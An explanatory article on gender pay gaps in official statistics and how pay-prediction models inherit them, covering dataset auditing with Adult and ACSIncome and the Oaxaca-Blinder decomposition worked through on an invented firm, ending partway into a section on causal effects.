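# Gender and salary associations in training data: how models reproduce them and how to audit for them

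## Pay gaps in data and what a model learns from them

The gender pay gap is the difference between what men and women earn on average. Most large collections of pay records contain one, usually in men's favour. A model built from such records tends to repeat the difference when it predicts someone's income, proposes a salary or ranks jobs for an applicant. The model has learned a gender-salary association, which is any statistical link in a dataset between people's gender and their pay, whatever its cause. The cause may be an employer who pays women less for the same job, a shortage of women in senior posts, or a fault in the records, and a model fits the association in the same way in each case.

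The raw pay gap is the difference between men's and women's average pay with nothing held constant. The adjusted pay gap is the difference that remains between men and women with the same recorded job, hours, education and other characteristics. People who argue about "the" pay gap are often citing different measures.

### How large the gap is

The latest official raw figure for the United States comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, the median woman in full-time work earned $1,127 a week and the median man $1,352, a ratio of 83.4 percent. The same $225 gap can be reported as women earning 17 percent less than men or men earning 20 percent more than women, depending on whose pay is used as the base.

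The ratio varies a good deal from one group to another. The Bureau's figures for that quarter give the following picture.

| Full-time workers | Women, median per week | Men, median per week | Women's pay as share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1,127 | $1,352 | 83.4% |
| Ages 16 to 24 | $720 | $813 | 88.6% |
| Ages 55 and over | $1,146 | $1,468 | 78.1% |
| White | $1,137 | $1,394 | 81.6% |
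| Black | $994 | $1,040 | 95.6% |
| Asian | $1,506 | $1,841 | 81.8% |
| Hispanic | $919 | $1,028 | 89.4% |
| Management and professional jobs | $1,493 | $1,910 | 78.2% |
| Service jobs | $760 | $876 | 86.8% |

Black women earn nearly as much as Black men because Black men also earn little. Black women earn 71 percent of what White men earn, so auditing by gender alone can be misleading.

The size of the gap also depends on which workers are counted and over what pay period. USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026), a digest of government statistics, gives women's earnings as 78 cents per man's dollar in 2025, including part-time and part-year workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an annual ratio of 82.1 percent for 2025 among full-time workers, meaning employees who usually work 35 hours a week or more, excluding the self-employed. That ratio is an average of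 eleven months because a government shutdown halted the October survey.

A second official series, published in the US Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* (2026), compares full-time, year-round workers. ABC News' *US household income top pre-pandemic levels for the 1st time* (2026) reports that women in this series earned nearly 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2025, up from less than 81 in 2024. The gap had widened for two years before it narrowed, according to the Center for American Progress' *Amid Rising Costs* (2026). Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics' seasonally adjusted weekly figures fell from 83.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 80.9 percent a year later. Because the two series moved in opposite directions even though both draw on the same household survey, the Current Population Survey, a shift of two or three points in a single year is weak evidence that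 employers have changed how they pay.

The European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, instead compares average gross hourly earnings, and for nearly all countries it counts only enterprises with ten or more employees. Eurostat's *Gender pay gap statistics* (2023) reports that women earned 12.7 percent less than men across the EU in 2021, and Via Baltica reported the same average for 2022. Eurostat issues new figures every February or March, so these are ageing. National gaps vary widely. Estonia's was 21.3 percent in 2022, while in Luxembourg women earned very slightly more than men in 2021. Euronews (2026) reported that the average woman loses an estimated €3,881 a year to the gap across the EU, €4,967 in Estonia and €322 in Belgium.

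The American gap of 17 percent and the European gap of 12.7 percent measure different things, so they don't show that American employers treat women worse than European ones. The American figure compares weekly pay, which rises with hours worked, while the European figure compares hourly pay, which mostly does not. The American figure also uses medians, which don't depend on how much the highest earners make, whereas the European one uses means, which do.

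### What economists dispute

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' release compares full-time workers but controls for nothing else. Estimates that control for hours, occupation, education and experience usually put American women's pay at about 95 percent of men's, though the figure depends on the method. In Europe, Eurostat statistically splits the raw gap into three parts: differences in the average characteristics of male and female employees, differences in the returns to the same characteristics, and a residual that neither explains. The adjusted gap is the sum of the last two. Eurostat's *Gender pay gaps in the European Union* (2025) continues this work with earnings data for 2022.

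Economists broadly accept that controls shrink the American pay gap, but they disagree about what this means. The causes usually proposed are the occupations women enter, the hours they work, lost earnings after motherhood, differences in salary negotiation, and employer bias. Surveys of the American Economic Association's members in 2000, 2011 and 2021 found no consensus.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to control for occupation. A fair comparison should hold occupation constant if women freely prefer certain lower-paid work, but if employers or schools steer them into it, doing so removes part of the unfairness the analyst wants to measure. The gap that remains after adjustment is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect discrimination or unrecorded differences such as night shifts or years in the trade. Eurostat treats the raw gap as broader than discrimination, and the adjusted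 gap can overstate or understate discrimination.

Differences in the occupations women and men hold do not fully explain the pay gap, at least at the level of detail that official statistics offer. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) found that women earned less than men in each of the 20 largest occupations for men. Women's earnings were closest to men's among software developers, at 94.5 percent, and were 77.3 percent of men's among medical and health services managers. The comparison among managers is rough because one job title can cover both the director of a hospital and the manager of a small clinic.

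The gap is also about twice as wide among workers over 55 as among those under 25. This may be because the effects of motherhood and slower promotion build up over a career, or because older women entered a less equal labour market and never caught up. The data cover only a single quarter of the year, so they fit both explanations equally well.

### What a model takes from the records

A developer building a model to predict pay usually starts with a table that has one row per worker. One column holds the target, the value the model must predict, which is either pay itself or whether pay exceeds some threshold. Other columns hold features, the model's inputs, such as job title, hours and education. Gender may be one of these features. It is also a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. A proxy is a feature that carries information about gender without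 naming it, such as a career break or the value "husband" in a column for family role.

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded targets. For a model that predicts an amount, "close" often means the smallest average squared error. Suppose a group of workers have identical features, so the model must give them all the same prediction, *c*. The sum of (pay − *c*)² over the group is smallest when *c* equals the group's average pay. The model's predictions therefore move towards the average pay of each group that its features let it distinguish. If it can distinguish men from women and their average pay differs, its predictions for them will differ too, regardless of why the averages differ.

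Training also does not test whether the averages in the data are reliable. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, the median for women working full time in construction and extraction fell from $1,272 a week to $863 between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. There are only about 230,000 such women, and the survey reaches a small fraction of them, so the drop is more likely to reflect chance than a pay cut of a third. A flexible model trained on either year's records could fit this sampling error as readily as a real pattern.

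Several kinds of system inherit pay gaps in this way. Income classifiers predict whether a person earns more than a set amount, which a lender or an advertiser might want to know. Salary estimators propose a figure for a given job and candidate. Job recommenders can reproduce pay gaps even when their data does not include pay, because they are often trained to predict clicks or applications. If women have mostly applied for lower-paid jobs, the system may go on ranking those jobs higher for women. Chat assistants have no pay column either, but the language models behind them learn to predict the next word of a text, and in doing so they learn whatever links between gender and salary the text contains. Those links matter when people ask an assistant what salary to request.

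### An invented firm

Real pay data are too tangled for anyone to check a method by hand, so it helps to have a firm whose pay rule is known exactly. This one employs 100 men and 100 women. Pay, in thousands of dollars a year, follows the formula

pay = 40 + 20 (if senior) + 5 (if male).

Sixty percent of the men and 30 percent of the women are senior. Half the women and a tenth of the men have had a career break. Within each gender, breaks are equally common among senior and junior staff. A break does not itself affect pay, so a senior woman earns 60 whether or not she has had one.

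| Group | Workers | Pay (thousands) | Of whom had a career break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior men | 60 | 65 | 6 |
| Junior men | 40 | 45 | 4 |
| Senior women | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Junior women | 70 | 40 | 35 |

Men's average pay is 40 + 20 × 0.6 + 5 = 57, and women's is 40 + 20 × 0.3 = 46. The raw gap of 11, or 19 percent of men's average, combines the premium for being male with the difference in seniority. Neither the formula nor most payroll files show why fewer women are senior.

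The median man at this firm earns 65 because more than half the men are senior, and the median woman earns 40 because more than half the women are junior. The same salaries give a gap of 25 by the American convention and 11 by the European one.

### Predicting pay and setting it

A developer trains a model on the firm's 200 rows, with seniority and gender as features. If the model is flexible enough, it recovers the formula exactly. It predicts 65 for a senior man and 60 for a senior woman, with zero error for every employee.

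Predicting 60 for a senior woman and 65 for a senior man is accurate as a forecast. An economist estimating how much the firm's women can save for retirement needs the 60, and a model that returned 65 for both would be wrong and would hide the gap. But suppose the personnel department uses the same model to write job offers. Two senior candidates apply, alike in everything but gender, and the woman's offer is 5 lower because she is a woman. The model is as accurate as before, but its output now sets the salary it used to predict. If she accepts, her salary of 60 enters the payroll, and the next model will train on it and look accurate again.

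An accuracy test cannot show that a model is suitable for setting pay, because it compares the model's predictions with what people earned without checking whether they should have earned that amount.

When the going rate for identical work differs by gender, an employer who follows it pays two people differently for the same job, even without ill will. The employer might answer that the model only gives the going rate and that no firm should have to pay more, but that rate is itself the result of many such offers.

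Many real uses of salary predictions fall between forecast and decision. A website that shows a candidate her "estimated market salary" doesn't set her pay, but if she asks for that amount, her request helps make the forecast come true. An auditor therefore has to find out who acts on the estimate before judging whether it is fair.

Economists distinguish two motives for unequal pay. Taste-based discrimination occurs when an employer dislikes dealing with a group and will lose money to avoid it. Statistical discrimination occurs when an employer, even one without any such dislike, cannot observe an individual's productivity and judges by the average of the person's group. A pay model has no tastes, and its reliance on group averages looks much like statistical discrimination. But the model's averages come from past pay, which includes whatever prejudice earlier managers acted on. An unprejudiced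 manager who follows the model's recommendations can therefore pass that prejudice on.

American law distinguishes two kinds of discriminatory conduct. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, as the firm would if it made the lower offer above. Disparate impact means applying a rule that does not mention the attribute but disadvantages one group more than another, without a sufficient business reason. For example, if the firm barred anyone with a career break from promotion, the rule would exclude 50 of the women and 10 of the men without mentioning gender, even though a career break does not itself affect what the firm pays.

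## Checking what a pay dataset records

The invented firm's payroll is easy to audit because every column means what its heading suggests. In real pay data, a column headed "income" may hold one person's salary, a couple's taxable income or an official's estimate, and the gender gap can differ between these measures. So before measuring a gap or testing a model, an auditor needs to know whose pay the data cover, what counts as pay, how the data account for working hours and which codes stand for gender. The auditor also needs to know whether anyone has capped the pay figures or reduced them to "above" or "below" a threshold, and what documentation exists.

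### Whose pay, and what counts as pay

Most pay datasets exclude some people, and the exclusion rules can affect men and women differently. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), a paper about documenting data preparation, gives counts for California from the 2015 American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey of households. A common set of filters keeps only people over 16 who usually work at least an hour a week and have an income above $100. These filters kept 54 percent of the males in the sample and 46 percent of the females, so the female share fell from 51 percent to 47. Any pay gap measured in the filtered data covers only people in work, which excludes, for example, a woman who gave up her job to look after children.

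Payrolls, too, leave out some workers, such as those employed by contractors. If a firm outsources its cleaning, and most of the cleaners are low-paid women, the raw gender pay gap on its payroll narrows even though nobody's pay has changed.

Surveys also lack data from people who won't answer. Citro (2024) writes in *Challenges in Measuring Household Income and Poverty* that income is "one of the most difficult items to obtain by asking people". Statisticians often fill the blanks with estimates, which is called imputation. *Welfare Effects of Labor Income Tax Changes on Married Couples* (2021) notes that the Census Bureau does this in the March edition of the Current Population Survey. Imputing incomes without using gender will shrink the gender pay gap in the data, while using gender will repeat the gap found among people who answered. An auditor should look for a column that marks the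 imputed values.

Datasets also differ in how they define pay. IPUMS USA, an archive of American census and survey records, has a separate variable for wage and salary income, which covers only money received as an employee. Many machine-learning datasets instead use total personal income, which adds investments, pensions and other sources. Men and women on identical salaries will show a gap in total income if the men own more shares. Bonuses cause a similar problem in employers' files. A table of base salaries shows no gap at a firm that pays men and women equal salaries but gives men larger bonuses.

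### Hours, gender codes, caps and thresholds

Annual pay depends on both the hourly rate and the number of hours worked. A woman who earns $30 an hour for 20 hours a week makes $31,200 a year, while a man who earns $25 an hour for 40 hours a week makes $52,000, even though his hourly rate is lower. To check whether an employer pays equal rates, an auditor needs data on hours as well as pay. The auditor also needs to know whether the dataset records contracted hours, hours worked or, as in the American Community Survey, the usual hours that respondents report.

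The ACS has two codes for sex, 1 for male and 2 for female, so nobody can use it to study the pay of nonbinary people. Related columns can change meaning over time. Before 2012 the survey recoded married same-sex couples as unmarried, as *Commuting to work and gender-conforming social norms* (2022) explains, so a model trained on data from before and after the change would learn from two definitions of marital status.

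A gender column can also be unreliable. German Credit is a set of loan records from the 1970s that fairness researchers often use. One of its codes covers women who are married, separated or divorced as well as single men, so it doesn't show an applicant's sex. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found that researchers were still extracting a "sex" column years after a corrected description of the data had appeared (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*).

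Statistical agencies cap high incomes to stop readers from identifying the people who earn them. Before 1996, the Current Population Survey replaced any income above a maximum with the maximum itself, according to IPUMS CPS's *Income Components*. Capping the invented firm's pay at 60 would lower the recorded pay of its 60 senior men from 65 to 60, men's average recorded pay from 57 to 54, and the raw pay gap from 11 to 8. The Census Bureau later switched to replacing each very high income with the average among similar high earners, which distorts group averages less.

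Developers of income classifiers turn pay into a yes-or-no target by recording only whether it is above a threshold, which loses much more information. In the invented firm, the gap varies greatly with the choice of threshold.

| Threshold (thousands) | Men above | Women above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| 50 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 62 | 60% | 0% | 60 points |

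A pay threshold of 50 separates senior from junior staff, so the premium of 5 for being male doesn't show up in the data. With a threshold of 42 or 62, the premium determines who in one whole grade of staff is above it. An auditor who receives only the yes-or-no column can't tell which case applies.

### Documentation

The answers to these questions are seldom in the data file, so the auditor depends on what the file's creators wrote down. The best-known template is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It has more than fifty questions about why the creators collected the data, how they processed it, whom it covers and who maintains it. Dataset nutrition labels add statistics, such as the distribution of each column, while data statements describe a text collection's language and speakers.

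A full datasheet takes time to write. Fabris and colleagues wrote three, and for the more than 200 datasets in their survey they settled for shorter "data briefs". *Smallset Timelines* proposes a picture that follows five to fifteen rows through a dataset's preparation and colours the values that the analyst changed, added or deleted. The picture makes the steps easy to follow, but so few rows won't show whether a filter removed more women than men. A table of male and female counts before and after each step would show this, and the paper includes one in an appendix.

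The most recent successor to these formats is machine-readable. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with 35 hand-written and 27 computed facts about each. The computed facts include how often each group has the favourable outcome and how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. A software package applies the documented preparation steps, so two teams can start from the same table.

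### The Adult dataset

Fairness researchers have used the Adult dataset more than any other, and almost every question above reveals a problem with it. Barry Becker extracted it from a Census Bureau survey of March 1994. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 people and 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours, race and sex. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Counting the rows of the published file gives these shares.

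| | People | Above $50,000 | Share above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32,650 | 9,918 | 30.4% |
| Women | 16,192 | 1,769 | 10.9% |
| All | 48,842 | 11,687 | 23.9% |

*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) measures such an imbalance by dividing the women's share by the men's. The result here is 0.36, whereas equal shares would give 1.

In the table's first column, men outnumber women two to one, though women made up nearly half of American workers in 1994. A tax variable probably explains the gap. Becker kept only people whose adjusted gross income was above $100, and the target came from adjusted gross income too, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)*, the page for a related dataset. Adjusted gross income is a person's total pre-tax income from taxable sources less certain items, such as retirement contributions. According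 to IPUMS CPS, the Census Bureau estimated this figure with a model that simulates tax returns rather than asking people for it.

IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1* adds that for 1992 to 2010, the value comes from the head of the tax filing unit. A married couple who file jointly are one unit. If the bureau entered the couple's income on the husband's record and nothing on the wife's, Becker's filter would have removed her and kept him. The file fits this pattern, with 19,716 husbands and 2,331 wives. In the training portion, 48 percent of the remaining wives are above the line, compared with 45 percent of the husbands. Part of Adult's gender gap therefore probably reflects whose name came first on a tax return, and a husband's "income" may include his wife's.

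Fabris and colleagues list further faults. About 7 percent of the rows have missing values, people tend to under-report income in surveys, and the file caps capital gains at $99,999. They also call the task contrived, since few people have a use for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Researchers have nonetheless used Adult to split the gap into causal parts, search for subgroups that models treat badly, and test corrections such as reweighing, and the file's peculiarities affect all of that work.

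### What Ding and colleagues found when they rebuilt it

The published file gives only the yes-or-no target, so for 25 years nobody could easily check what a different threshold would have done. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the file to its source and rebuilt it. For each column of Adult, they searched more than 400 variables in the original survey for one that, together with the columns already identified, matched every row exactly. They matched 13 of the 15 columns, counting the target, and very nearly matched country of birth. They could not identify the last column, a survey weight. The rebuilt version has 49,531 rows and gives income in dollars.

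In 1994, the median income was $26,000, and an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of the whole population, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Oddly, a standard logistic regression classifies 85 percent of people correctly overall but 92.7 percent of women. A developer who compared accuracy by gender would conclude that the model works better for women than for men.

The model's accuracy of about 93 percent on women mostly reflects how few women in the data earn above the pay threshold. A program that answered "below" for every woman would be right 89 percent of the time, only about 4 points less than the trained model. The model's accuracy on men is about 81 percent, some 11 points better than answering "below" for every man. Because a model could misclassify every high-earning woman and still score 89 percent on women, accuracy is a poor measure of how many women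 a lender using the model would wrongly turn down.

Ding and colleagues then moved the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000, trained a new model at each step, and measured how far each model violated two fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires a model to give favourable predictions to both groups at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires this only among people who are actually above the threshold. Violations of both criteria varied substantially with the threshold.

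The team also tested three standard correction methods: one alters the training data, one constrains the training and one adjusts the finished model's output. Enforcing either demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more at income thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. Adult, with its $50,000 threshold, therefore understates how much accuracy would be lost at a threshold close to the median. When the team enforced demographic parity during training, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people earned more than the threshold that the estimates of equal opportunity became too uncertain to rank the methods.

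An income threshold is useful only alongside the filters that define the sample. *Smallset Timelines* kept the threshold at $36,000 for California and changed only who was in the sample. With the usual filters, 43.8 percent of women were above the threshold. When the researchers put back people who had not worked or had reported no income, the figure fell to 29.4 percent. The gap between men and women in a model's rate of high-income predictions also changed significantly in California, though not in Connecticut or Utah. Two studies that report results for women in California at a $36,000 threshold may therefore describe different populations.

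### ACSIncome, the replacement

Ding and colleagues built a successor, ACSIncome, from the American Community Survey. It uses the filters described earlier, ten features and, by default, the same $50,000 threshold. The 2018 edition has about 1.66 million rows. About 37 percent of people are above the threshold, so always answering "below" is right 63.1 percent of the time. The best model they tried was right 79.7 percent of the time. Anyone can use the free software package folktables to choose a state, a year from 2014 to 2018, a threshold and different filters.

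The new dataset is better than Adult for auditing pay in that it records each person's own income and comes with a full datasheet. But it keeps some of Adult's other faults. Its target is total personal income rather than salary, and analysts must apply each record's survey weight for the results to represent the American population.

With data for every state, the team could test whether a result from one state held in others. They compared White and Black people, so the figures don't apply directly to gender. One correction method reduced the violation of demographic parity by 10 percent in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by nearly 5 percent elsewhere. When the team trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall, and a model that satisfied demographic parity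 in the first state could violate it in the second. An employer with offices in several states would be unwise to rely on a test in only one of them.

Results were more stable over time. Models trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, but their violation of demographic parity stayed almost constant, with or without a correction. However, this is a weak test of stability because it covers only five calm years before the pandemic.

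The team also tested whether more and newer data would shrink the disparities. In the rebuilt Adult, a model correctly identified 58.0 percent of the high-earning White people and 46.5 percent of the high-earning Black people, a difference of 11.5 points. In ACSIncome, which has more than thirty times as many rows and is 24 years newer, the difference was 14.8 points. The comparison is rough because $50,000 was a much more common income in 2018 than in 1994, and the two datasets define income differently. A cleaner experiment would keep the year and the income threshold fixed and vary only the number of rows.

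The reasoning behind the result doesn't depend on that comparison. A larger sample reduces chance errors, but it doesn't remove a difference that exists in the population. If the invented firm grew to two million workers under the same pay rule, a model would still learn 65 for a senior man and 60 for a senior woman, with more certainty. More rows also can't make income fully predictable from ten features. Some errors will remain, and the developer's choices affect which group bears more of them.

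### Whether researchers have retired Adult

Fairness researchers still use Adult. Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses of it in fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021, more than for any other dataset. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a review of software research, found it in 48 studies, compared with 17 for a survey of medical spending. Both counts include work from before the critique, but newer papers use Adult too. *FairRF* (2026), *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) all test their methods on Adult and on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the pair "canonical fairness benchmarks". *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its benchmarks, including Adult, "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning", although Adult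 has missing values.

Other researchers have adopted the replacement, and some have also taken up the criticism of the threshold. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses Californian ACSIncome data with sex as the protected attribute. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups* (2025) uses both the rebuilt Adult and ACSIncome, and sets the ACSIncome threshold at the median by default. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) drops the threshold and predicts the logarithm of income, but it ignores the survey weights, so its results describe the sample rather than California. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) tests on both Adult and ACSIncome. Work in this area usually uses the 2018 survey, so even the replacement data is eight years old.

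Adult is still useful for comparing new methods with old ones because researchers have used it for so long, and Fabris and colleagues grant that using it at least signals that nobody made up the data to suit the algorithm. But success on Adult is a poor guide to success on other datasets. Simson and colleagues ran seven correction methods and an uncorrected baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, training 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and many of the corrections changed the scores by no more than 0.01. How well the other columns predicted the protected attribute was one of the strongest influences on how much a method helped. An auditor can measure this on an employer's own records before choosing a method.

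## Measuring the pay gap in the data and splitting it into parts

Once an auditor knows what the pay column records, they can measure the gap with simple arithmetic. Splitting it into parts takes judgement, because the same 200 salaries can support more than one split, and people often quote the results as if they settled whether an employer discriminates.

### Means, medians and rates

The invented firm has a gap of 11 in average pay and 25 in median pay, and 60 percent of its men earn more than 50, compared with 30 percent of its women. These measures can change by very different amounts. If the firm demoted 11 of its 60 senior men, the gap in averages would shrink from 11 to 8.8, but the gap in medians would fall from 25 to 5, because senior men would no longer be a majority of the men and the median man would earn 45. Medians can jump like this in any firm with few pay grades, so an auditor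 who tracks only the median could report a large improvement after only a few people change grade.

If the 200 people are the firm's whole workforce, its pay gap is exactly 11. If they are a random sample from a larger workforce, the gap is an estimate that would vary from sample to sample, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a difference between two averages, the standard error is the square root of (men's pay variance ÷ number of men + women's pay variance ÷ number of women). Here that is √(96/100 + 84/100), or about 1.34. The usual 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap, from 8.4 to 13.6. A sample of 20 men and 20 women with the same gap and spread of pay would give an interval from 5.1 to 16.9. For the 30-point difference in the share earning more than 50, the full sample gives an interval from 17 to 43 points.

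Some quantities have no simple formula for the standard error, so analysts use the bootstrap. They draw men and women at random from the data, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the original size. Then they recalculate the gap, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times and measure how much the gap varies across samples.

### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

Part of the firm's gap exists because more of its men are senior. Economists usually measure such a part with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published in 1973. The method starts by fitting a separate line for each gender:

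men's pay = *a*ₘ + *b*ₘ × senior

women's pay = *a*𝓌 + *b*𝓌 × senior

"Senior" is 1 for senior staff and 0 for juniors, so *a* is junior pay and *b* is the premium for seniority. A line fitted by least squares always passes through the averages. If *s* is the share of a gender that is senior, men's average pay is therefore *a*ₘ + *b*ₘ*s*ₘ, and women's is *a*𝓌 + *b*𝓌*s*𝓌. Subtracting one from the other, then adding and subtracting *b*ₘ*s*𝓌, gives

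gap = *b*ₘ(*s*ₘ − *s*𝓌) + [(*a*ₘ − *a*𝓌) + (*b*ₘ − *b*𝓌)*s*𝓌].

The term before the square brackets is the explained part, which comes from the difference in seniority. The bracketed term is the unexplained part, which comes from differences in pay at the same seniority and is one version of the adjusted pay gap. Each additional feature, such as education or hours, adds its own product to the explained part.

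At the invented firm, junior men earn 45 and junior women 40, and seniority adds 20 for both. The explained part of the gap comes from the difference in senior shares and is 20 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 6. The unexplained part is 45 − 40 = 5. Predicting women's pay with the men's formula gives the same split. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (2021) describes this method as fitting the line to men only, using it to predict a male wage for each woman, and averaging the differences between the predicted and actual wages. The predicted average for the firm's women is 45 + 20 × 0.3 = 51, which is 6 below the men's average and 5 above the women's actual average.

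A simpler method fits a single line to everybody, with a column for gender, and takes that column's coefficient as the adjusted gap. At this firm it also gives 5. But unlike Oaxaca-Blinder, it assumes that seniority, education and every other feature affect men's and women's pay equally.

### Whose premium to use

Suppose seniority adds only 15 to a woman's pay, while men's pay stays the same. Women's average falls to 44.5 and the gap widens to 12.5. The explained part is the difference in seniority multiplied by the seniority premium, and we can now use either the men's premium or the women's.

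| Premium used | Explained | Unexplained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's, 20 | 6 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Women's, 15 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 |

Both rows are correct. Men earn 5 more than women among juniors and 10 more among seniors, and the unexplained part is an average of those two differences. The average is taken over the women, who are mostly junior, when men's premium is the reference, and over the men, who are mostly senior, when women's premium is the reference.

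The choice of premium can change which group appears underpaid. If seniority added 30 to a woman's pay, junior men would earn 5 more than junior women, and senior women 5 more than senior men. The total gap would be 8. Using the men's premium would leave an unexplained gap of 2 against women, while using the women's premium would leave a gap of 1 against men.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real earnings. Using data on about 870,000 full-time, year-round workers from the 2016 American Community Survey, they compared men with women, Black with White workers, and native-born with foreign-born workers, each within a single state or industry. In 35 of 217 comparisons, the explained or unexplained part changed sign when the reference group was switched. In 11 of those, at least one of the two conflicting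 estimates differed from zero at the 5 percent significance level. That is a fairly low bar, since the other estimate could still be statistically indistinguishable from zero. The counts also combine the gender, race and birthplace comparisons. Still, an analyst who uses only one reference group cannot detect a reversal.

More flexible models don't remove the problem. Quintero and colleagues found that in hospital data, linear regression produced reversals in 27 of 139 patient subsets, while TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables, produced them in 76. In the earnings data, a model made of many small decision trees produced 29 reversals, slightly fewer than the 35 from linear regression.

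Averaging the two answers can hide a disagreement between them. In the example with a premium of 30, the average of 2 and −1 is 0.5, which suggests almost no unexplained gap, even though the firm pays men and women differently in both grades. Another option is to fit one line to all staff, without a gender column, and use its premium. At the original firm, that premium is about 21.5 rather than 20, because senior staff are more often men and the line attributes some of the reward for being male to seniority. The explained part therefore grows to 6.5 and the unexplained part shrinks to 4.5.

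Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both references. They list Leythienne and Pérez-Julián's 2021 paper for Eurostat among the analyses that report only one without arguing against the other. An employer with few grades can do better by publishing the gap within each grade and the numbers of men and women in it.

The choice of reference matters even more when the pay column contains only "above" or "below". In 1955, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting differences in rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that it matches Oaxaca-Blinder when the outcome is yes or no, all the features are categories and the analyst uses ordinary least squares. For the original firm, Kitagawa's method gives these results in percentage points.

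| Threshold (thousands) | Gap in share above | Explained, using men's rates | Explained, using women's rates | Explained, using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 62 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

At a threshold of 50, seniority explains the whole gap, even though every woman earns 5 less than a man in the same grade. At 62, seniority explains half the gap or none of it, depending on which gender is the reference. In actual pay, seniority explains 6 of the gap at this firm and leaves 5 unexplained, whichever gender is the reference, so the disagreement comes entirely from reducing pay to a yes-or-no column.

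### Why "unexplained" does not mean discrimination

The part of the pay gap due to differing coefficients could reflect discrimination, but *Closing the U.S. gender wage gap requires understanding its heterogeneity* (2018) cautions that unrecorded factors related to productivity could also produce it. Oaxaca (1973) interpreted this part as the effect of discrimination, and many people still do.

Suppose the invented firm paid no premium for being male. It paid 39 to juniors and 59 to seniors, plus 10 to anyone with a professional certificate, which 60 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women in each grade held. Junior men would average 45 and junior women 40, while senior men would average 65 and senior women 60, as before. An auditor whose data had no column for certificates would again find that 5 of the gap was unexplained, although the firm paid everyone by the same rule. If women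 instead had more unrecorded qualifications than men, the unexplained part would understate how much less the firm paid them than equally qualified men.

The explained part isn't necessarily fair either. "Explained" means only that a recorded difference accounts for that part of the gap arithmetically. The calculation takes the shares of men and women who are senior as given, whatever caused them. If the firm's managers promoted men over equally good women, the whole explained gap of 6 would result from discrimination in promotion.

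### Whether to hold occupation and seniority constant

The argument for holding job differences constant is that equal pay is about people who do the same or comparable work. A hospital might pay every nurse one salary and every surgeon a higher one, regardless of gender. If most of its nurses are women and most of its surgeons are men, it has a large raw pay gap, even though women and men in the same job earn the same. An audit of pay decisions therefore has to separate them from decisions about who trains as a surgeon. The European Union's pay-transparency rules follow this logic, since their trigger is a 5 percent gap among workers in comparable jobs.

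However, employers decide whom to promote and often which job to offer, so holding seniority constant can hide discrimination in those decisions. In the extreme, a firm could give men and women different job titles for identical work. A comparison within titles would then find no pay gap, because no man and woman would share a title.

Holding seniority constant can also distort the part of the pay gap that remains. Suppose managers hold women to a higher standard for promotion. The women they promote will tend to be more able than the men in the same grade. If the firm pays all its senior staff equally, the adjusted gap is zero, although it pays the women less than men of equal ability.

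Both sides have a point because they are asking about different decisions. An auditor who wants to know whether managers set pay fairly within a grade needs the comparison within grades. An auditor who wants to know whether the firm treats women fairly overall can't excuse the gap by pointing to the firm's own promotions. A reasonable rule is to hold constant what was settled before a worker joined the firm, such as a degree, and to audit what the employer decides, such as grade, as an outcome. At the invented firm, that means reporting the gap of 5 within grades and then investigating why 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women are senior. Schooling may also have been unfair, but the rule keeps the auditor from blaming the employer for it.

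### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

*Decomposing mental health inequities*, an analysis of British health data, points out that Oaxaca-Blinder makes no assumption about which features cause which. This makes it easy to apply, but the explained part of the gap then mixes features that gender influences with features that merely happen to differ between men and women. Separating them requires a causal model.

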